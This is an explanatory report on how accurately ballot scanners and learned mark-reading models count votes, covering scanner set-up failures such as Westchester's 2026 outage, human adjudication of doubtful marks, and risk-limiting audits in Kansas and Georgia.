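Zhao and colleagues trained a model on Stanislaus County ballots and tested it on ballots from Merced County, where the scans had only three-quarters of the resolution. It worked reasonably well on the Merced ballots, but not as well as on the Stanislaus ones. They reported that further training on Merced ballots significantly improved the model's outlines of the marks, but they gave no error rate for the model without that training. Before using a model trained elsewhere, an election office would want to know that error rate and the share of the extra errors with confidence scores above the threshold.

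That share could be large. If a new scanner fails to capture a faint pencil stroke, the model receives an image of an empty oval and correctly classifies that image as empty with high confidence.

An office could check a model locally by having people read a sample of its accepted ballots. Supporting a limit of 1 error in 10,000 targets requires 30,000 error-free targets, or about 350 ballots as long as Pueblo's, which a small team could read. But a marking style that 1 voter in 1,000 uses would be missing from about 70% of samples of 350 voters. The check also requires ballots marked by real voters, which an office has only once voting has started. Ballots from the previous election are available sooner but may have come from a different printer.

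Officials can also watch the rejection rate. If a machine normally sends 2% of contests to review and suddenly sends 6%, something has probably changed. A steady or falling rate is less informative, because a scanner that loses faint strokes turns doubtful marks into apparently empty ovals. Officials would then have fewer ballots to review even as the machine missed more votes.

### Faults in the election's set-up

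A machine can detect every mark correctly and still assign votes to the wrong candidates. The scanner may find ink in the third oval of a contest, but it relies on the election's data files to match that oval to a candidate. If the files are wrong, a learned model will misassign the vote just as a darkness threshold would, even when a high confidence score for the mark itself is justified.

CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, lists four recent failures of ballot scanners in American elections. Scanners gave wrong totals in Antrim County, Michigan, and Windham, New Hampshire, in 2020. Scanners rejected the ballots in Mercer County, New Jersey, in 2022 and in Westchester County, New York, in 2026.

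In Antrim, officials changed some ballots late and did not update all of their equipment. As a result, the scanners and the central software matched ballot positions to different candidates. The first totals showed Joe Biden winning a county that Donald Trump had carried, which was so unlikely that people noticed almost at once. A swap between two township board candidates might have gone unnoticed.

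In Windham, creases ran through the ovals on some folded postal ballots, and the scanners read some of the creases as votes. If the voter had already used every vote in the contest, the false vote created an overvote, which cancelled the voter's real votes. In both places, officials promptly recounted the ballots and certified the correct results. Princeton CITP notes that officials elsewhere are not always willing or able to do this.

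Westchester's failure, much like Antrim's, began with a late change that reached only some of the machines, but the scanners behaved very differently. Katz (2026) reported in *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’* that on election day, November 3, voting machines in all but one of the county's municipalities failed to accept ballots. The county's Board of Elections first blamed the thickness of the paper, then withdrew that explanation, according to Fox 5 NY's *Westchester County ballot scanners down due to issue with paper ballots*.

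The state Board of Elections traced the failure to a change in one municipality's contest, which required new programming for the machines. Wilson, in *Programming error caused glitch in Westchester voting machines*, identified the municipality as the village of Ardsley. The county tested the new programming and installed it on the early-voting machines and Ardsley's election-day machines. Election-day machines elsewhere kept the old version and could not recognise the ballots. County officials had tested those machines, but only before the change.

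Voters kept filling in paper ballots, and poll workers put them in orange emergency bags. The state board said the bags stayed under bipartisan control. Yi and Campbell (2026) reported in *Voting machine snafu may delay results in NY House race* that both parties sought a joint court order on how to count the ballots. Election staff scanned 15,467 emergency ballots on Wednesday and 63,980 on Thursday, according to preliminary figures in News 12's *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues* (2026). The county announced on November 10, a week after the election, that it had scanned all the emergency ballots, according to News 12's *Board of Elections* (2026).

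Part of the county lies in New York's 17th congressional district, where the Republican Mike Lawler was defending his seat against the Democrat Cait Conley. Allegations of fraud began on election day. According to *Ballot machine glitch hits New York county in tight race*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, pro-Trump influencers including Laura Loomer and Scott Presler claimed without evidence that Democrats were trying to steal the election. Claudia Tenney, a Republican member of Congress, made a similar accusation.

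The accusation made little sense even in theory, because stopping people in Westchester from voting would mostly have hurt Conley. Hindustan Times, citing a CNN analysis, reported that the county voted for Kamala Harris by 26 points in 2024 and was the only one in the district that Lawler lost that year. Lawler conceded to Conley before the county had finished counting, as CBS News reported in *Rep. Mike Lawler calls Cait Conley to concede N.Y.-17 race* (2026). The county executive has promised a bipartisan review after the results are certified, according to The Croton Chronicle's *Updated statement from County Executive Ken Jenkins on the Election Day fiasco*.

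The state board stressed that the scanners had rejected ballots they couldn't recognise "rather than incorrectly tabulating them". Rejecting ballots is the better way to fail, because everyone knew about the problem within hours and the paper was safe. But it still made a lot of work for staff, who scanned nearly 80,000 ballots in the first two days and had more to do, and the delay gave people time to spread false claims.

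A scanner can protect against some set-up faults by checking a code on each sheet against its data files and refusing any sheet that doesn't match. The check won't catch files that have the right code but list the candidates in the wrong order. To find that error, officials can run a test deck in which each candidate in a contest gets a different number of votes. If two candidates have five votes each in the deck, swapping them leaves the totals unchanged and the test misses the error.

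A test checks only the programming and ballots used in it. In Westchester, feeding one final ballot into any election-day machine outside Ardsley would probably have revealed the fault. So the most useful rule may be to retest every affected machine after any change to a ballot or the programming, even if the change concerns a single village. Retesting takes time, which is short when a change comes just before an election.

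Princeton CITP estimates that about one failure like these occurs per election cycle among roughly 9,000 jurisdictions, or 0.01% of the time. The estimate can include only failures that somebody noticed. Rejected ballots are much easier to notice than wrong totals, so the estimate probably misses more cases like Antrim than like Westchester.

### Deliberately altered printing

Someone with access to ballot printing could also try to cause misreadings on purpose. In studies published in 2025 and 2026, Mahmood, Kamal, Acharya and their colleagues used altered printing to make learned models misread ovals. The alterations still worked after the ovals were printed and scanned, though less often than in simulation. These were laboratory experiments, and they don't show that anyone has done this in an election.

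A confidence threshold offers little protection against deliberate alterations because the same model produces both the reading and the confidence score. An alteration that makes the model misread a ballot can also raise its confidence in the wrong answer. Random errors tend to fall near the boundary between "vote" and "empty", where scores are low, but there is no reason to expect deliberate errors to fall there.

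The main defence is to control the printing. Officials can limit who handles the files and compare printed sheets with the approved design before sending them out. Inspecting a sample of sheets may miss an alteration that affects only a few precincts, and a small change can be hard to see. People can read the voter's mark without the model, so the paper remains a safeguard if somebody checks it.

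### A second reader

If one machine can be confidently wrong, an obvious precaution is to have another one read the same ballots. How well this works depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In the Humboldt test, the network misread 24 of 68,612 targets and the two-threshold program misread 72. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of targets that both misread would have been

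24 × 72 / 68,612 ≈ 0.025

or about one in 2.7 million targets, comfortably within the federal limit of 1 in 500,000. In fact they both misread 15. The threshold program misread about 0.1% of all targets but 62.5% of the ones the network misread, about 600 times its usual rate.

That is why Barretto and colleagues' cautious combination, which also flagged contests for review when the two programs disagreed, still left 15 of the network's 24 errors. It caught the other nine because the threshold program had found a mark in its doubtful range. The two programs gave conflicting definite readings on 26 targets, but the network was right on all of them, so reviewing those conflicts caught none of its errors.

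In the lenient combination, the threshold program decided any target that the network had flagged, unless the mark fell within the threshold program's own doubtful range. It decided 1,035 flagged targets and got 31 wrong, or 3%. Among targets that the network had accepted, it misread only 0.06% of those it decided. A weaker program is therefore a poor choice for deciding the marks that a better program flags, because its error rate is highest on those marks.

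The two programs probably shared so many errors because they worked from the same crops. If a crop cuts off half the oval, both programs lose the same ink. A second reader would be more independent if it used its own scan and its own method of finding the ovals. If it were a learned model, it would also need different training ballots. Human readers who look at the same images as the machine, as the typists who enter Australian Senate ballots do, can also share its errors.

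Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a better pairing is possible. All 73 of their subtraction program's errors were false votes, while 13 of the learned model's 15 were missed votes, so the two programs can have shared at most two errors. If officials had reviewed every target where the programs disagreed, they would have checked fewer than 90 of the 92,780 targets and left at most two errors, assuming they decided every case correctly.

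This result is calculated from the published totals, and the team did not test it. Two errors in 92,780 would still be about ten times the federal limit. The low number of reviews also depends on clean, flat paper, because the subtraction program would report many false votes on a batch of wrinkled ballots, and officials would have to check them. Even so, removing at least 13 of the learned model's 15 errors would take fewer than 90 reviews, whereas the cautious combination in Humboldt needed about 1,800 extra reviews to remove nine. Having two readers that fail in different ways seems to matter more than having each be very accurate.

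A second program that checks how the first read the marks will not detect a setup error if both use the same data files. In Antrim, a second program could have agreed with the first about every oval and still credited the votes to the wrong candidates.

### Whether rejection treats voters equally

A threshold can lower the overall error rate while helping some groups of voters much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Letting a model decline its least confident cases improved average accuracy, but it often widened the gaps between groups and lowered accuracy for some of them. The problem was worst when the model had learned to rely on a clue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't for everyone.

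The hypothetical figures below show how this could happen with ballots. Half the voters fill in their ovals and half draw crosses, and the machine is more often confident when it misreads a cross.

| | Filled ovals | Crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misread without any review | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Sent to officials | 500 | 500 |
| Misreadings among those sent | 90 | 40 |
| Misreadings among those accepted | 10 (0.1%) | 160 (1.7%) |

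Crosses are twice as likely as marks in the other group to be misread before review, and 16 times as likely afterwards. This is despite the machine sending officials the same number of marks from each group, and review reduced errors in both.

Suppose each misreading loses a vote, and the two groups support opposing candidates. Without review, the candidate whose supporters draw crosses loses 100 more votes than the opponent. Review cuts the total number of lost votes from 300 to 170 but widens the difference to 150. A threshold can therefore reduce errors and still make it more likely that the wrong candidate wins.

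A group's error rate can even rise if the readings that go to officials are more accurate than the ones the machine keeps. If the machine sent officials 1,000 crosses and had misread only 10 of them, it would keep 190 errors in the other 9,000, or 2.1%, slightly more than the original 2%. Fewer votes would still be lost in total.

As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any rejection, and rejection then improved accuracy for all of them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proposed another training method with the same aim. Both methods require the developer to decide in advance which groups matter. For a ballot reader, styles of mark would be a practical choice, since people can label them from the image without knowing anything about the voter.

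Nobody seems to have measured these effects on real ballots. Barretto and colleagues cite a 2001 report by a Georgia voting commission, which found some evidence that the rate of voter error on scanned ballots differs between demographic groups. They thought a learned model might narrow the gap because it reads marginal marks better, but they called for research to test this. Their results combine all kinds of marks, so they don't show whether crosses were more likely than light marks to be misread with high confidence.

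Ballots are secret, so researchers can't directly compare voters by age or race. They could compare precincts, or postal ballots with those from polling places, but a difference between precincts may reflect the pens or the scanner instead of the voters. The dispute over South Korea's sorting machines shows how easily people can take an uneven rejection rate as evidence of fraud. To find confident misreadings, researchers would also need people to examine ballots the machine had accepted, since those errors don't appear in the rejection rate.

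## How reliably do officials decide the ballots sent to them?

Sending a doubtful mark to officials reduces errors only if they read it more accurately than the machine would have. The Humboldt error rates are based on the assumption that officials make no mistakes, although Barretto and colleagues described adjudication as slow and potentially subjective.

### How Colorado decides a doubtful contest

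The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 18. Uniform Counting Standards for Paper Ballots* (2023) requires a county whose equipment allows on-screen ballot review to set it to queue every blank ballot, overvote and write-in vote. For marginal marks, the county follows the manufacturer's specifications unless the state has set different conditions for using that system.

A resolution board then decides each queued ballot. In a partisan election, the board has at least two election judges (election workers) from different major parties, and every workstation needs its own board. For nonpartisan elections, Rule 18 requires only two judges, but the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2024) defines every resolution board as bipartisan.

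If the machine found no votes on a ballot, the judges first check whether the voter used a pen or a style of mark that the scanner couldn't detect. They then apply the Colorado Secretary of State's guide to voter intent, which has pictures of marks and explains how to count them. Any mark in the target is a vote unless it is a stray mark, a hesitation, part of a written note or a choice that the voter corrected. A write-in vote with a misspelt surname counts if the spelling is reasonably close, but a first name alone doesn't count, even if only one eligible candidate has that name.

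The guide still leaves room for judgement, because a hesitation and a small vote can look the same. The Colorado Sun's *Ballot count offers window into Colorado's election safeguards* (2026) describes a ballot in Boulder County in 2026 on which the voter had put tiny dots in the ovals on one side. The machines could not read the dots, but a Democratic and a Republican judge both accepted them as votes because of the pattern. A single dot on a ballot with otherwise well-filled ovals would look more like a hesitation, and it might never reach the judges because the ballot would not be blank.

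The El Paso County Clerk and Recorder's *Duplication and Adjudication* describes how the county records these decisions. The judges' decision appears as a digital mark on the ballot image, and a log of their decisions stays with the ballot's record. If the scanner can't read the sheet, a bipartisan board examines each contest and another judge copies the voter's choices onto a new ballot. A second bipartisan board compares the two ballots and sends back any copy with a mistake. The document describes no such check for decisions that judges make on screen.

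Rule 18 has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the two judges. They can't pass the ballot to the county's canvass board, which certifies the results, because Justia's copy of Rule 10.3.3 bars that board from determining voter intent. The county presumably has to bring in a supervisor or another team.

Rule 18 doesn't require judges to record that they disagreed. For a copied ballot, the log must include the reason for copying and the judges' names and signatures. The entry could be the same whether the judges found the choice obvious or argued over it for ten minutes. Without a record of disagreements, a county can't tell how many of its decisions might have gone the other way with different judges.

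### Counting mistakes and disagreements over intent

Most of the published figures on human accuracy concern counting ballots, not deciding whether a mark is a vote. These are separate sources of error, since an official can miscount ballots after reading each one correctly, and officials who count perfectly can still disagree about a mark. Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012) had groups of people count ballots by hand in an experiment and found error rates of up to 2%. Ansolabehere and his co-authors studied recounts in New Hampshire and Wisconsin and found that first counts by scanner were on average more accurate than first counts by hand.

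These results are a good reason not to replace scanners with hand counts, but they don't show how often officials misjudge a doubtful mark. Judges on a resolution board decide one contest at a time and leave the tallying to software. Recounts are also a poor measure of disagreement over voter intent, because they change totals both by reinterpreting marks and by correcting administrative mistakes. Those corrections made up most of the changes in Wisconsin's 2016 recount.

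Minnesota's 2008 Senate recount comes closer to measuring disagreement, because the campaigns disputed individual ballots. *Towards Improved Paper-Based Election Technology* (Barney Smith, Lopresti and colleagues, 2011) describes the 6,737 challenged ballots, about 1 in 430 of those cast. There were about 31 times as many challenged ballots as votes in Coleman's initial lead of 215, so a fairly small bias in settling them could have decided the seat.

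However, a campaign in a close race has a reason to challenge clear votes for its opponent, so the challenge rate is not the rate at which impartial officials would disagree. Of the 620 ballots the researchers examined, 484 had ovals filled in as instructed, 173 had partly filled ovals, 30 had X's and 14 had check marks (some had more than one type). Voters had written something on 116 of the ballots. Many of the challenges must therefore have concerned something other than a faint or unusual mark.

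The people examining these ballots also recorded whether they thought each vote was valid. The collection contains the kind of ballots on which officials are most likely to differ, but Barney Smith and colleagues report how closely the examiners agreed about the tilt of the page and not how often they agreed about the votes.

People probably do much better on ordinary marginal marks, as the Humboldt labellers did with light and partly filled ovals. Officials' error rate must depend heavily on whether the machine sends them thin X's or scribbles that might be corrections.

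### How human errors add to machine errors

If r is the rejection rate, the error rate of the whole system is

total error = (1 − r) × residual error rate + r × human error rate

All the rates have to use the same unit. In the Humboldt test, the network sent 2.135% of targets to officials and misread 0.0357% of the targets it accepted. If officials misread 1% of the targets they reviewed, the total would be

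0.97865 × 0.0357% + 0.02135 × 1% ≈ 0.056%

or about 1 in 1,800. With perfect officials it would be 1 in 2,900.

No measured error rate seems to be available for officials deciding doubtful marks, so the human error rates in the table are assumptions. Each entry is the expected number of misread targets out of 68,612, including those that officials misread.

| Program | Targets reviewed | Officials misread none | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
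|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient combination | 430 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 59 | 68 |
| Network alone | 1,465 | 24 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 68 |
| Cautious combination | 3,242 | 15 | 18 | 31 | 47 | 112 |

The cautious combination is the most accurate only if officials misread fewer than about 0.5% of targets. It sends them 1,777 more targets than the network does, and the network had misread only nine of these (0.51%). If officials misread a larger share, the extra review adds more errors than it removes. If they misread more than 3%, even the network sends them too many targets, and the lenient combination is more accurate.

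The same comparison works for any threshold. Moving the threshold to send more marks to officials makes the count worse if they misread the additional marks more often than the machine does. Officials may do badly on the most doubtful marks and still improve the count by reviewing a larger group of easier ones.

Even if officials misread only a small share of the targets they review, their errors can outnumber the machine's. This happens above 1.6% for the network alone and above 0.46% for the cautious combination. The fewer errors the machine makes among the readings it accepts, the more the final result depends on the officials.

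A human error rate of 1% per target may be too high, though, because officials review whole contests and most of the targets in them are easy. If each reviewed contest has five targets, the network's 1,465 targets make up 293 contests. If officials decide one contest in 100 wrongly, they make about three wrong decisions, each affecting one or two targets. That is 0.2% to 0.4% of the reviewed targets, which would leave the cautious combination slightly ahead. An office that measured its officials' errors per contest and used that rate in a formula that requires errors per target could wrongly conclude that extra review was harmful.

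Even careful officials would struggle to keep the whole system within the federal limit of 1 error in 500,000 targets, if that limit applied to their decisions as well as to the machine's readings. If the machine made no errors among the readings it accepted, officials could misread no more than 1 in 3,000 reviewed targets at a rejection rate of 0.6%, 1 in 10,000 at 2%, and 1 in 25,000 at 5%.

### Showing officials the machine's guess

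Adjudication software could show officials how the machine would have read a doubtful mark. That might save time and prevent slips, but it might also lead them to accept a wrong reading. No published experiment seems to have tested this with ballots. Barney Smith and colleagues mention experiments on a different influence, whether students' predispositions affected how they read ambiguous marks, but their paper doesn't give the results.

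Evidence from radiology suggests that wrong machine suggestions could mislead officials. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. The effect on election officials should be smaller because most ballot marks are far easier to read than a mammogram. But officials mainly see the marks that were hard for the machine to read, where its suggestion is most likely to be wrong.

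For example, suppose the machine sends officials 1,000 contests and its tentative reading is wrong in 100 of them. Without seeing that reading, officials would decide 10 contests wrongly. If they see it, they make two mistakes where the machine is right, but they also accept some of its wrong readings. Showing them the reading helps if they accept 5% of the wrong ones, which brings their total to seven mistakes, but does harm if they accept 20%, which brings it to 22.

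A team with one judge from each party gives little protection against the influence of the machine's suggested reading. The judges may watch for favouritism towards the other side's candidate, but both see the same suggestion and neither has a partisan reason to distrust it. It would be safer to hide the suggestion until the judges have entered their own decision, then ask them to look again if the two differ. An election office could also test the suggestion's effect by hiding it for a random half of the contests and having a separate panel check the decisions.

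### Separate readers and batches of marks

In blind double review, two people decide the same contest without seeing each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. As in Australia's Senate count, the benefit depends on whether the first two people make different mistakes.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 reviewed contests are clear, and each reader makes a slip on 0.5% of them. The other 10 are so ambiguous that a reader has an even chance of disagreeing with a court's final decision. One reader would make about five errors in each group. Two readers working without seeing each other's decisions, with a third to break ties, would make almost no errors on the clear contests but still about five on the ambiguous ones. Double review therefore corrects most slips but does little to resolve disagreements over voter intent.

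It does at least reveal the disagreements. In this example, the two readers would differ on about 15 contests, and the office would know which ones to examine more carefully. Colorado's judges work together, so they can discuss the rules, but one can also simply go along with the other. If they entered separate decisions before discussing each ballot, the county could measure how often they disagree, with little added work.

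Batch review is designed mainly to save time. *Improved Support for Machine-Assisted Ballot-Level Audits* (Kim, Carlini and colleagues) describes OpenCount, a program that counts scanned ballots a second time for an audit. It shows an operator a grid of voting targets in order of darkness, and the operator picks out the filled ones. The operator can limit the grid to one contest, or run a second classifier and look only at the targets on which the two methods disagree.

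OpenCount can also superimpose a stack of images that should all match, making one composite from the darkest value at each pixel and another from the lightest. Ink on any one of the images will show up in the dark composite. If something looks wrong, the program splits the stack into two groups of similar images, and the operator checks each group. OpenCount uses this method to check printed features such as party labels. Barretto and colleagues cite earlier work by Cordero and others that used it to check how a scanner had read voters' marks.

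The results so far are encouraging but limited. Kim and colleagues processed more than 560,000 ballots from 12 elections. When the same operator ran an election through the old and new versions of OpenCount, the results matched on at least 99.9% of ballots in all but one election. Officials in Napa County compared 559 paper ballots with OpenCount's records and found no differences, so probably fewer than about 1 in 190 ballots had an error. Most of the 559 ballots presumably had ordinary marks, so this is weak evidence about ballots with doubtful marks.

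Showing an operator similar marks together should make their decisions more consistent, and it can also hide which candidate each mark would help. However, a grid of single ovals removes the evidence that the Boulder judges used, so that voter's dots would be indistinguishable from other people's hesitation marks. One careless choice can also affect dozens of votes. Batches are therefore best for confirming clear marks, and any marks that remain doubtful should go to people who can see the whole ballot.

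### How much work review creates

The three Humboldt programs in the table sent about 0.6%, 2% and 5% of targets to officials. Suppose those rates applied to a county with 100,000 ballots, each with 17 contests of five targets. The programs send whole contests to review, and every contest here has the same number of targets, so the share of contests sent equals the share of targets sent. The table assumes that a two-person team takes one minute per contest, which is a guess, and that doubtful contests occur independently.

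| Share of contests reviewed | Contests reviewed | Ballots with at least one | Hours for one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 10,200 | 10% | 170 |
| 2% | 34,000 | 29% | 567 |
| 5% | 85,000 | 58% | 1,417 |

Ten teams working eight hours a day would finish in about two days at the lowest rate, seven at the middle one and 18 at the highest. Blind double review would take about as many staff hours as these two-person teams, plus the time to settle differences.

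If the 2% rate referred to ballots, 2,000 of the county's ballots would need review. If each had one doubtful contest, a single team could review them in about 33 hours instead of 567.

Because doubtful marks cluster on the same ballots, fewer ballots would need review than the table suggests. A team that has worked out how a voter marks choices can also decide the rest of that ballot quickly. But the table excludes blank ballots, overvotes and write-in votes, which Colorado's judges must review regardless of the machine's confidence score.

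Counties without on-screen review software have much more work, because officials may have to copy a whole ballot to settle one contest. In a study by Barney Smith and colleagues, trained operators took about 10 minutes to record all the relevant marks on a ballot, though they noted more detail than an election office would need. If copying took that long, the 29,000 ballots in the middle row would require about 4,800 hours.

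A heavy workload could also reduce officials' accuracy. Raising the rejection rate from 2% to 5% would give them two and a half times as many targets to review. If rushing increased the share they misread from 0.2% to 0.4%, they would make five times as many errors, and their contribution to the total error rate would rise from 0.004% to 0.02%.

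## How can officials find misreadings the machine accepted?

Officials who review only rejected ballots can't tell how many accepted ballots the machine misread. For example, two counties might each send 2,000 ballots to review, with the same mix of faint ticks and stray marks. If one county's machine read all its accepted ballots correctly and the other's counted 500 crossed-out ovals as votes, officials in both counties would do the same work and notice nothing wrong.

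To find the 500, people have to compare the machine's records with the accepted paper ballots. They have to draw the ballots at random, because staff who choose which boxes to open will tend to pick convenient ones. Images are a poor substitute for paper here, since Australia's auditors needed the original Senate ballots to find some faults in the scans.

In November 2026, audits in Kansas found misreadings that the machines had accepted. According to KMUW's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026), the audits shifted fewer than 100 votes in three close statewide contests, in an election with 1.119 million voters. The state's elections director, Bryan Caskey, attributed the changes to voters who had partly filled an oval, circled a name or otherwise marked the ballot oddly. These were still misreadings under the law, even if the machines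 had, as he said, "worked exactly as they are designed to". A scanner would not normally flag a circled name beside an empty oval.

People who check ballots by hand also make mistakes. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that Wyoming's counties hand-counted 5% of ballots in certain races in 2026, and that Campbell County traced all 10 discrepancies it found to its human counters. Auditors should therefore reread a ballot before attributing a discrepancy to the machine.

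### Sampling more heavily at low confidence

If wrong readings tend to have lower confidence scores, an office can find more of them by checking more ballots that scored just above the acceptance threshold. Suppose a machine accepts 100,000 ballots and misreads 100 of them, with 50 among the 5,000 lowest-scoring ballots and 50 among the other 95,000. If the office can check 2,000 ballots, a random sample of all accepted ballots would include about 2 misreadings, while a random sample of the 5,000 lowest-scoring ballots would include about 20.

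| How the office draws 2,000 ballots | Low scores | High scores | Misread ballots found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all ballots | 100 | 1,900 | 2 | 70 |
| Best split for estimating the total | 372 | 1,628 | 5 | 60 |
| Half from each group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 70 |
| Low scores only | 2,000 | 0 | 20 | No estimate possible |

Splitting the sample evenly between low-score and high-score ballots finds about five times as many misread ballots as drawing the whole sample at random. That helps an office that wants examples to learn from or wants to know which marks cause trouble. But it doesn't give a better estimate of the total number of misread ballots. Each misread ballot in the low-score sample stands for 5 ballots in the county, while each one in the high-score sample stands for 95, so finding one more or one fewer in the high-score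 sample by chance changes the estimate by 95.

To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the office should divide the sample in proportion to

N√(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of ballots in a group and p is the share of them that the machine misread. In this example, that means sampling low-score ballots about four times as heavily as the rest, though most of the sample still comes from the high-score group. The office won't know p in advance, but it can make a rough guess from an earlier election or a small first sample.

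Officials need to check high-score ballots as well as low-score ones, because half of the misread ballots in the example have high scores. Faults in an election's data files can also affect any ballot, however clear its marks. Even if officials checked 1,000 high-score ballots and found no errors, up to about 285 of the 95,000 could still be misread, by the rule of three.

### Risk-limiting audits

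A risk-limiting audit checks only that the reported winner really won. In the version that needs the fewest ballots, officials compare individual ballots with their cast vote records. They first finalize the full set of records and a list of how many ballots each box holds. Then they produce a random number in public, often by rolling dice, and use it to choose ballots. People read each chosen ballot themselves and compare their reading with the machine's record. They continue until the evidence for the winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

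The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that person actually lost. With a limit of 5%, a wrong result would lead to a full hand count at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean officials can be 95% sure that a confirmed result is right, because that also depends on how likely a wrong result was before the audit.

The number of ballots to check depends on the lead. If the reported winner leads by V votes among N ballots, let μ be V/N. One misread ballot can inflate the lead by at most two votes, so if the wrong person won, the machine must have misread at least V/2 ballots, or a share μ/2 of them all. The chance that n random draws miss every one is at most (1 − μ/2)^n. Setting this equal to the risk limit α gives approximately

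n = 2 ln(1/α) / μ

which is about 6/μ when α is 5%.

In Kansas, the Republican Pat Proctor won the race for secretary of state by about 5,600 votes, or 0.5% of the ballots. If he had really lost, the machines would have misread at least 2,800 ballots, or 1 in 400. A random sample of about 1,200 ballots with no discrepancies would be enough to confirm his win at a 5% risk limit.

Audits also need a rule for what to do when a record is wrong. The Kaplan–Markov formula, a common choice, calculates

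P = (1 − μ/2γ)^n / [(1 − 1/2γ)^s (1 − 1/γ)^t]

where s and t are the numbers of sampled ballots whose records inflate the lead by one vote and by two. Auditors can stop once P is no higher than the risk limit. The constant γ is slightly above 1, often 1.039. If it were exactly 1, a single two-vote error would make the denominator zero, and no sample short of a full count would be enough.

With that value of γ, the Kansas race needs 1,243 ballots if every record matches the paper. Each one-vote error in Proctor's favour adds about 270 ballots, and each two-vote error adds about 1,360. A fuller version of the formula requires somewhat fewer ballots when there are errors that hurt the winner.

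A less accurate machine therefore means auditors have to check more ballots, even if its errors are too few to change the winner. If 1 ballot in 1,000 had a one-vote error in Proctor's favour, the sample would grow to around 1,700 ballots. At 3 in 1,000, it would be about 6,900. At 4 in 1,000, the audit would probably end in a full hand count, even though the errors would inflate his lead by only 0.4% of ballots, which is less than the lead itself.

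### What a confirmed winner reveals about accuracy

An audit can confirm the winner of a lopsided race without showing that the machine is accurate. The table gives the number of ballots auditors need to check at a 5% risk limit if they find no discrepancies, and the error rate that a sample of that size would rule out with 95% confidence.

| Lead as a share of ballots | Ballots to check | Upper limit on ballots misread in that contest |
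|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 622 | 1 in 210 |
| 0.5% (Kansas) | 1,243 | 1 in 415 |
| 0.1% | 6,224 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.02% | 31,126 | 1 in 10,400 |

In a contest with a 10% lead, if a machine misread 1 ballot in 60, the audit sample would still contain no misreadings more than a third of the time. The reported winner would be correct, but the result would not show that the machine is accurate enough for a closer race. The sample also covers only the contests that officials chose to audit.

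Some states check a fixed share of ballots instead. In Ohio, bipartisan teams hand-count 5% of each county's votes in two statewide races and one local race, according to WVXU's *Bipartisan teams are auditing Ohio's election. Here's how it works* (2026). If two rounds of counting don't match the machines, the state authorises a hand count of the whole county. A fixed share is simple to explain, but it can be too many ballots in one race and too few in another. Checking 5% in the Kansas secretary of state race would mean about 56,000 ballots, far more than 1,243. In the closest Kansas House race, decided by 70 votes out of about 7,600, it would mean 380 ballots, but a comparison audit would need about 675.

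To compare single ballots, officials must be able to match each sheet with the machine's record of it, for example by a number that a central scanner prints on the sheet. Georgia's auditors compare whole batches instead. Homan (2026), in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*, describes how twenty people rolled a ten-sided die to produce the number used to select the batches. Workers in all 159 counties then counted those batches by hand. Comparing batches takes far more work than comparing single ballots, since errors may be concentrated in a few batches. It also makes errors harder to trace, because a difference in totals doesn't show which ballot caused it.

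In 2024, Georgia counted 442 batches of ballots by hand, and 381 matched the machine totals exactly, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). The other 61 were within the margin of error that officials expected. Many of those differences were probably hand-counting mistakes, because a separate check of every ballot image in the state found only 87 ballots with discrepancies.

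Georgia has since expanded its paper audits. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* describes a 2026 law that added several federal and statewide races and capped the risk limit at 6% for 2026 and 5% from 2028. In November 2026 the state audited 20 contests and hand-counted more than a million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

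### Georgia's second reading of every image

Georgia also has a company, Enhanced Voting, use different software to read the image of every ballot. A 2024 state law required this for that year's general election, and the state has repeated it since. Over 90% of the ballots in the 2024, 2025 and spring 2026 audits came from the state's touchscreen devices. Scanners count these ballots from the QR code, while Enhanced Voting's software reads the printed text.

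*Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program checks recorded votes against ballot images. The program reads the name of the ballot style and looks up which contests should be on the sheet. It matches each printed contest title against that list, then reads the voter's choice. If it can't match a title, or its confidence in a choice is too low, it lists the ballot for county officials, who look at the image and enter the selection. For hand-marked ballots, it detects marks in the ovals. The program then compares its reading with the cast vote record for that ballot and its totals with the batch totals, and officials examine any differences.

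Knowing the possible answers makes this much easier than reading arbitrary text, since a garbled name will usually match no candidate rather than the wrong one. The method had more trouble in May 2026, when the share of ballots needing review rose to 1.14% from 0.09% the previous November. Wilson, Musick and colleagues (2026), in *Ballot Image Audit Report*, attribute the increase to longer ballots, on which one unreadable contest sent the whole ballot to review, and to party questions whose titles differed only in the final digit. The answers to those questions were all "yes", "no" or blank, so they couldn't be used to identify the question.

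| Election | Ballots | Sent to officials | Discrepancies, machine-printed | Discrepancies, hand-marked | Ballots per discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 5,297,262 | 0.26% | 1 | 86 | 61,000 |
| November 2025 | 1,581,539 | 0.09% | 3 | 11 | 113,000 |
| May 2026 | 2,081,900 | 1.14% | 16 | 143 | 13,000 |
| June 2026 | 1,111,856 | 0.10% | 0 | 23 | 48,000 |
| November 2026 | 4.2 million | Not reported | 14 | 190 | 21,000 |

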